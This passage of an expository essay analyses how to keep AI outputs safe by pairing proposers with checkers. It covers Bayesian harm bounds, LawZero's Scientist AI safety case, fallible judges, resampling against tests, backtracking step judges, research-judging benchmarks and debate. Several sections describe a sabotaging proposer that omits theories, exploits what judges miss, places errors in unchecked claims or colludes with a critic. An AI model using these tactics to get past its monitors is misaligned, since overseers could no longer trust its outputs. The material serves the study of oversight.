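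This cautious figure is at least as high as the true risk whenever the true theory *T*\* has the highest posterior. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as that of *T*\* and its posterior is no larger, so its predicted harm can't be lower. If the observations are independent, come from one unchanging process and can distinguish the true theory from the others, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. But nobody knows how much data this takes, and until then the figure can be too low. If a third theory is true and predicts certain poisoning but has a posterior of 1%, its product is only 0.01, so the procedure still reports 60% when the true risk is 100%.

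A different bound works without independent observations, which matters because an AI system's own actions affect what it observes later. When *T*\* is true, the quantity 1/*P*(*T*\*|*D*ₙ) does not rise on average as observations arrive. A standard result called Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$P(T^*\mid D_n)\ge \delta\,P(T^*)\quad\text{for every } n.$$

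The procedure can therefore keep every theory whose posterior is at least *δP*(*T*\*) and use the worst prediction among them:

$$h(a,T^*)\;\le\;\max_{T:\;P(T\mid D_n)\,\ge\,\delta P(T^*)} h(a,T).$$

For *δ* = 5% and a true theory with a prior of at least 1%, the threshold is 0.05%. Theory B is well above it, so the bound is 60% and the procedure refuses.

Both arguments assume that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior, and that the procedure calculates posteriors and predicted harms exactly. The second also needs a lower limit on the true theory's prior. If the theories are computer programs and each extra bit of length halves the prior, a 100-bit program has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The threshold is then so low that the procedure has to keep almost every theory that the data haven't flatly contradicted. Some of these predict disaster whatever the town does, so the procedure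 rejects every action.

When the calculations are exact, the decision can be made by arithmetic alone, without a network. But as Dalrymple and colleagues note, exact Bayesian inference over theories usually takes far too much computation. Researchers therefore train networks to approximate the posterior, and the network's role depends on how its estimate is used.

### Scientist AI

The best-known design of this kind is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Bengio now develops it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. LawZero's *Research* describes the design as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". The estimator is meant to predict events without having the goal of making any of them happen, and could block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

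*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, in the form of a formal safety case. Its neural network, called the Predictor, is trained on data that separate facts from claims. For example, a program turns "the water is safe" on a council's website into "the council stated on this date that the water is safe". The Predictor then has to explain why the council wrote this, and one possible explanation is that the water is safe. This is supposed to teach the Predictor to estimate what is true instead of imitating what people write.

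Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor may forecast that a warning will cause a panic, but training gives it no reason to prefer a panic or avoid one.

For harder questions, a second network called the Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the answer, such as "some old pipes contain lead". The Predictor estimates how likely they are, and the system averages over them. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of harm, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the log-odds rise by 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

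The Explainer therefore proposes and the Predictor decides. Bengio and colleagues describe the Predictor as a verifier of the Explainer's statements, but it is a learned judge and can be wrong. Their safety argument concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous one. They group possible Predictors by how well they score in training and prove that

$$P(\text{training gives a dangerous Predictor})\;\le\; C\times R,$$

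where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group at random initialisation, and *C* limits how much training can increase that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If *C* is 100 million, it is 10%.

The proof does not give a value for *R* or *C*. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way. If there were 40 questions and the errors were independent with even odds, the Predictor would underestimate the danger on all of them about once in a trillion cases. But errors in neural networks can share a cause. A Predictor that has failed to learn how lead dissolves could underestimate the danger in all 40 questions about the new chemical. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that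 favours harmful outcomes, though harmful Predictors could still share some feature that training does favour.

The guarantee is also relative to the exact posterior given the available data. If nothing in the town's records suggests lead pipes, an ideal Predictor would approve the chemical too. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, and the safety of larger agents built around the Predictor. The concern that a network may have learned things its outputs don't reveal is only partly resolved, because some of what it has learned may be impossible to express as statements.

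LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026) presents the safety case as a formal argument that depends on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The paper lists requirements for the program that separates facts from claims but does not provide a finished algorithm. LawZero is also working on extending the design to agents.

### Demoting the estimator to a proposer

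A network that estimates harm could be limited to suggesting theories, while trusted code calculates the risk by importance sampling. For each proposed theory, the trusted code would have to calculate four numbers:

- the theory's prior probability;
- the probability that the theory gives to the data;
- the probability that the action causes harm if the theory is true;
- the probability *q*(*T*) with which the network proposed the theory.

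It would then weight each theory by *P*(*T*)*P*(*D*|*T*)/*q*(*T*), as in the gravitational-wave analysis, and average the predicted harms using the self-normalised weights. This estimate converges to the posterior average if the network proposes every theory that matters, though the number of draws needed can grow exponentially with the mismatch between *q* and the posterior.

If the network always proposes A, every weight is 0.099 and the estimated risk is 0.1%. This is below the 1% limit, so the procedure approves the chemical even though the correct average is 3%. The network can cause this error by omitting lead, without making any false statement about it. As with the missing molecular shape, the effective sample size doesn't reveal the omission, and noticing that the average weight is too low would require a list of all the theories.

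If the network proposes B once in a million draws, about 99 out of 100 runs with 10,000 draws contain only A and give a result of 0.1%. A run in which B appears once gives about 50%. Both results would mislead the town, but only the 0.1% result leads to approval.

A defensive mixture that draws a tenth of the theories from the prior would help here. B would then make up at least 0.1% of the proposals, and with 10,000 draws per run, only about one run in 22,000 would miss it. This doesn't protect against missing a theory with a prior of one in a billion, even if the data have since made that theory quite likely.

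The trusted code could also assume the worst about everything the network has left out. Let *r* be the share of the prior that belongs to theories nobody has proposed, *L* the highest probability that any of them could give to the data, and *Z* the sum of *P*(*T*)*P*(*D*|*T*) over the proposed theories. The missing theories then have a combined posterior of at most

$$\frac{rL}{Z+rL}.$$

If the network proposes only A, then *r* is 0.01, *Z* is 0.099 and *L* is at most 1, so the missing theories have a posterior probability of at most 9.2%. If all of them predicted certain poisoning, the total risk would be about 9.3%. The procedure would therefore refuse the chemical even though nobody had mentioned lead. This bound is sound however the network chooses its theories.

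Its weakness is that more data can make it useless. To get an approval with A's predictions, the network would have to leave at most 0.09% of the prior unexplored. If 20 water readings were added, each of which A predicts with probability one half, the unexplored share would have to be below one part in a billion, because some unknown theory might have predicted all of them perfectly. If we know from the instruments that measurement noise prevents any theory from giving a reading a probability above 0.6, about one part in 40,000 is enough. A real town keeps thousands of varied records, and somebody would have to prove a similar limit for each kind.

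Showing that an action is safe is much like proving that a formula has no solution. A network can show that an action may be dangerous by presenting one theory, because anyone can calculate how well the theory fits the data and what it predicts. Approving the action requires ruling out serious danger under every theory, including those nobody has presented, and a failed search doesn't do that.

All this assumes that each theory is a program that gives probabilities to the data. Engineers can write such programs for water chemistry or a power grid, but nobody can write one that calculates how likely a town's emails would be if its council were hiding an inspection report. Scientist AI handles such questions by having the Predictor estimate the probabilities of statements in ordinary language. Importance weights could correct for which statements the Explainer prefers to propose, but not for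 errors in the Predictor's probabilities, so the decision would still depend on a trained estimator. If the Predictor gave the tap-water result a probability of 50% under A and 1% under B, the calculated risk would be 0.11%, and the procedure would approve the chemical even though the Explainer had proposed the correct theory.

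## Tasks where the only judge is fallible

Nobody has written a specification for a wise research plan, a fair housing policy or a clear essay, so no sound checker exists for them. A person or a learned judge has to decide which proposals to accept, and either can be wrong. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts research advice among the tasks "without uniquely verifiable solutions" and wants benchmarks that cover such tasks.

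Separating search from acceptance can help even when the only judge is fallible, if judging an answer is easier than producing one. Researchers disagree about how often that is true.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, thinks checking work is usually easier than producing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he rejects Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. He writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anybody can quickly see whether it works.

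John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replies in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition comes from NP problems, whose answers are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is a request for a program that eventually halts. Such a program is easy to write, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

Christiano answers that the user doesn't have to accept every program that halts. If it's unclear whether a program halts, the user can ask for one that obviously does, just as someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring one of 6.0000001 inches. As a checker, the user gives up completeness but keeps soundness. This works for programs because one without loops or recursive calls always halts. It works less well for policy advice, where an argument can look obviously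 right and still be wrong. Wentworth worries about a proposer that searches for such cases, which would fool both the user and any formal test.

Christiano also points out that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one. Wentworth replies that this is true only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He says that if missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano responds that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught".

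How much protection a fallible reviewer gives depends on how much harm a single bad answer can do. If a reviewer catches 20% of sabotaged answers, a proposer that sabotages every answer has only an 11% chance of getting ten in a row past the reviewer, but the first has an 80% chance of getting through. A company that can reverse a bad decision may be able to tolerate that risk, but a government deciding whether to release a modified virus can't.

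In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano holds a stronger view, that verification is generally easy in some absolute sense. The difference matters because judging can be easier than producing and still be unreliable. A plan might take a year to write and a week to judge, and one judgment in ten might still be wrong. The value of the judge's approval depends on how often the judge accepts bad answers and how common good answers are.

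### How false acceptances add up

Let *g* be the share of candidates that are good, *t* the probability that the judge accepts a good one and *f* the probability that it accepts a bad one. The share of accepted answers that are good is then

$$\frac{g\,t}{g\,t+(1-g)\,f}.$$

Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is good, and that the judge accepts every good candidate and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts the good one and about ten bad ones. So although the judge is right about 99% of all candidates, only about 9% of those it accepts are good.

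With 100,000 candidates, the judge accepts about 100 good answers and 999 bad ones, so the share of good answers is still 9%. To raise that share to 99%, the judge would have to accept no more than about one in 99,000 bad candidates. A second judge with the same error rate would raise it to 91% if the two judges' mistakes were independent. If the second judge accepted half of the bad answers the first had accepted, the share would be only 17%, and if both made the same mistakes, it would stay at 9%.

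A sound checker has *f* = 0, so every accepted answer is good whatever *g* is. With a fallible judge, the proposer affects both *f* and *g*. If it learns what the judge overlooks and gets half of its bad candidates accepted, the share of accepted answers that are good falls to 0.2%.

More sampling can make the chosen answer worse when the user keeps the candidate with the highest score. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good answer. A batch of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of containing one, and a batch of 100,000 almost certainly does. Training a proposer on the judge's scores has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge overrates.

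### Retrying until the tests pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming tasks. Language models wrote programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. The researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the programs that had passed. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. An incorrect solution converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

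Weaker models' programs were more likely to pass the ordinary tests and fail the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, several of these models could not match the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts. A model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, where a wrong program is more likely to be the first to pass. Suppose each attempt is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 0.1% of the time on the other half, and the tests pass 1% of wrong programs. Then about 99% of the accepted programs are right with one attempt per problem, but only about 55% are right with unlimited attempts.

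Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to wrong answers. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computing was free. When the penalty was large enough, the best limit was zero.

These models are now old, and newer ones write far better programs, which raises *g*. The limit still applies to any test that sometimes accepts wrong answers, though not to a sound checker such as Lean's kernel.

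### A step judge that can send the search back

Long answers give a judge many chances to make mistakes. Suppose a language model writes an answer in *H* steps, and a learned *step judge* scores each partial answer. The ideal score is the probability that the model would reach an acceptable answer if it continued from there. A procedure could choose each next step with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times the score of the extended answer. With ideal scores, it would produce only acceptable answers, in the same relative proportions as the model does.

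*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors in the scores accumulate. In its example, a model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. Acceptable strings should contain *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the judge scores every partial string that ends in *a* 10% too high. The procedure then chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%. In strings of 10,000 letters, it produces about 5,238 *a*s instead of about 5,000, give or take 50. The strings are all acceptable, but they hardly overlap with those the procedure should produce.

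Their algorithm, VGB, lets the procedure undo steps. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989. At each move, VGB does the following:

1. With probability one half, it stays where it is.
2. Otherwise, it either goes back one step or adds a new one. Going back has a weight equal to the judge's score for the current partial answer. Each possible next step has a weight equal to the model's probability for it times the judge's score for the extended answer.
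3. After a fixed number of moves, it stops. If the answer is incomplete, it starts again.

Suppose the current partial answer has a score of 0.2, and the model considers two next steps equally likely. If the extended answers score 0.3 and 0.1, the forward weights are 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to 0.2, so the walk is as likely to go back as forward. If both extensions score only 0.02, the earlier score was probably too high. The forward weights then add up to 0.02, and the walk goes back with probability 10/11.

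The method works because of detailed balance, as in Metropolis–Hastings. Let *π*(*y*) be the probability that the model writes the partial answer *y*, let *V̂*(*y*) be the judge's score for it, and let *u* be the same answer without its last step. The flows in the two directions match:

$$\underbrace{\pi(u)\,\pi(y\mid u)\,\hat V(y)}_{\text{from } u \text{ to } y}\;=\;\underbrace{\pi(y)\,\hat V(y)}_{\text{from } y \text{ back to } u}.$$

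From a complete answer, the walk can only go back, so in the long run it visits each complete answer in proportion to *π*(*y*)*V̂*(*y*). If the final scores are exact, these are the correct proportions. Errors in earlier scores affect only how long the walk takes to reach these proportions.

To bound that time, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the final score is exact and that every earlier score is within a factor of 1 + *ε* of the ideal score *V*\*:

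$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{\hat V(y)}{V^*(y)}\;\le\;1+\varepsilon .$$

Apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the walk then needs

$$H^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4\,\ln(1/\delta)$$

moves. It ends at a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + *ε*)*H*), and those answers follow the target to within a total variation distance of *δ*. With restarts, the total grows roughly as *H*³, so doubling the length of the answer multiplies the work by about eight. Testing only finished answers can take a number of attempts that grows exponentially with *H*.

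The assumption is demanding. If a partial answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of working out, the judge's score has to be close to one in a billion in relative terms, and a hopeless partial answer must get a score of zero. Learned judges may not meet this standard, so the paper also proves a result for errors that are small on average over the target. It doesn't require exact final scores, but it guarantees less. Apart from a fraction *δ* of the target, the procedure produces each answer at least

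$$\frac{\delta}{48\,H\,(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as often as it should. For *H* = 100, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 5%, an answer could still appear about 116,000 times too rarely.

In one experiment, a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, and VGB used exact final scores. The lengths of VGB's test cases were closer to the correct distribution than those from the procedure without backtracking (an error of 69.8 against 92.2). The two methods' test cases were about equally varied, and VGB generally needed more computation.

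For an essay or a research plan, the final score comes from a fallible judge too. If that judge accepts 1% of bad answers, the share of good answers is still 9%, because VGB accurately reproduces the judge's judgments, including the mistaken ones. Backtracking can stop errors from accumulating over the steps, but it can't correct errors in the final score.

### How well models judge research

Research proposals are a useful test because a bad choice can waste months and no program can identify the best proposal. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored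 one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would agree with the preferences 77% of the time. They based this estimate on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher whose preference was being tested. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

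Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on these pairs, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though they were instructed not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

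The human judgments are not very reliable either. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 used little computation and had no web search. More time might improve both the researchers' judgments and Fable 5's. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who can all be wrong about which project will succeed.

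*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) relies less on opinion. It pairs experiments from published machine-learning papers with versions whose method has been deliberately flawed. Claude Opus 5 identified the sounder version in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. A human check suggested that about 86% of the pairs were valid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%. The models were again sensitive to the order of the two versions, and they tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional.

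A proposer could exploit that preference. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A judge that rewards presentation will tend to accept the polished proposals.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that an AI judge can give scores close to a human panel's average and still rank the proposals differently, so comparing average scores can miss the disagreement. AI judges agreed with the panel's rankings less than individual human reviewers did.

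### Checking the parts that allow it

Most work that needs a fallible judge also has parts that a program can check. A report on whether to close a road to cars includes sums, quotations and perhaps a traffic simulation. A program can redo the sums, confirm that each quotation appears in its source and rerun the simulation. The judge can then concentrate on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the benefits justify the inconvenience.

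Suppose the report makes 40 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is only 13%. If sound checks find every error in 35 of them and the proposer fixes those errors, the chance rises to 77%. If a judge also catches nine out of ten errors in the other five, it rises to 98%.

These figures apply only to accidental errors. A hostile proposer would keep the 35 checked claims correct and put its errors in the other five, choosing errors that the judge tends to miss. It could also mislead the reader without making any false claim. For example, it could leave out the one study that found more accidents on the surrounding roads, and each quotation would still match its source.

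*Can we safely automate alignment research* applies a similar division to AI safety. It is more optimistic about automating research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods than about conceptual work, where neither helps much. For example, an AI system could prove a theorem about a training method and Lean could check the proof, but that wouldn't show whether the theorem's assumptions describe the systems that companies will build.

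Splitting the work therefore guarantees each checked part but not the conclusion. Someone still has to judge whether the parts support the conclusion and whether anything important is missing.

### Debate before a human judge

AI safety researcher Jan Leike suggests in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a second model can help with the remaining judgment. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase, but they can much more easily decide whether a possible bug is real once a model points it out.

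In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. Suppose one model claims that closing a road would cut injuries by 30%. Its opponent might object that the estimate ignores the surrounding roads, and the first model might reply that the study behind the estimate counted them. The judge can settle this by reading one page of the study, without redoing the whole analysis.

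In theory, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, as interactive proofs can, if both sides play perfectly and the judge is a polynomial-time program. But a human judge can misunderstand the arguments, and the models may not play perfectly.

The critic can still make a large difference. In the earlier example, the judge accepted one good answer and ten bad ones. If a critic exposes nine of the ten, half of the accepted answers are good, up from 9%. If its false objections also lead the judge to reject half of the good answers, the share falls to a third. If the critic misses the same flaws as the judge, or cooperates with the proposer, the share stays at 9%.

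The dispute between Christiano and Wentworth also applies to debate, which works only if people can recognise a flaw when somebody points it out. Christiano cites a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reports that even laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth answers that people would rarely notice flaws too hard for them to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Wentworth also suggests that the unreliability of juries shows that a lawyer can correctly identify a flaw in another's case without convincing ordinary people. Another commenter points out that juries may instead be unreliable because they misunderstand or ignore the rules they are supposed to apply.

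Christiano has a good way to settle such arguments about software. If the judge can't follow an explanation of a security flaw, the critic can prove its point by breaking into the system. A successful attack is a certificate that the software is insecure, regardless of the critic's honesty or eloquence. A critic who thinks a housing policy will raise rents in ten years can't offer a comparable certificate.

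A judge learns less when a critic finds nothing than when the critic finds a problem. Another participant in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* notes that repeatedly finding and fixing problems doesn't show that none are left, and ordinary prose has no certificate format that could show this.

Users can at least test the critic and the judge together by planting known flaws, as *Tampered ML* does for judges alone. If the critic and judge catch 95 of 100 planted flaws, they will probably catch most flaws of the same kind. That result is a much poorer guide to how many flaws they would catch if a capable proposer chose the flaws after studying what they miss.
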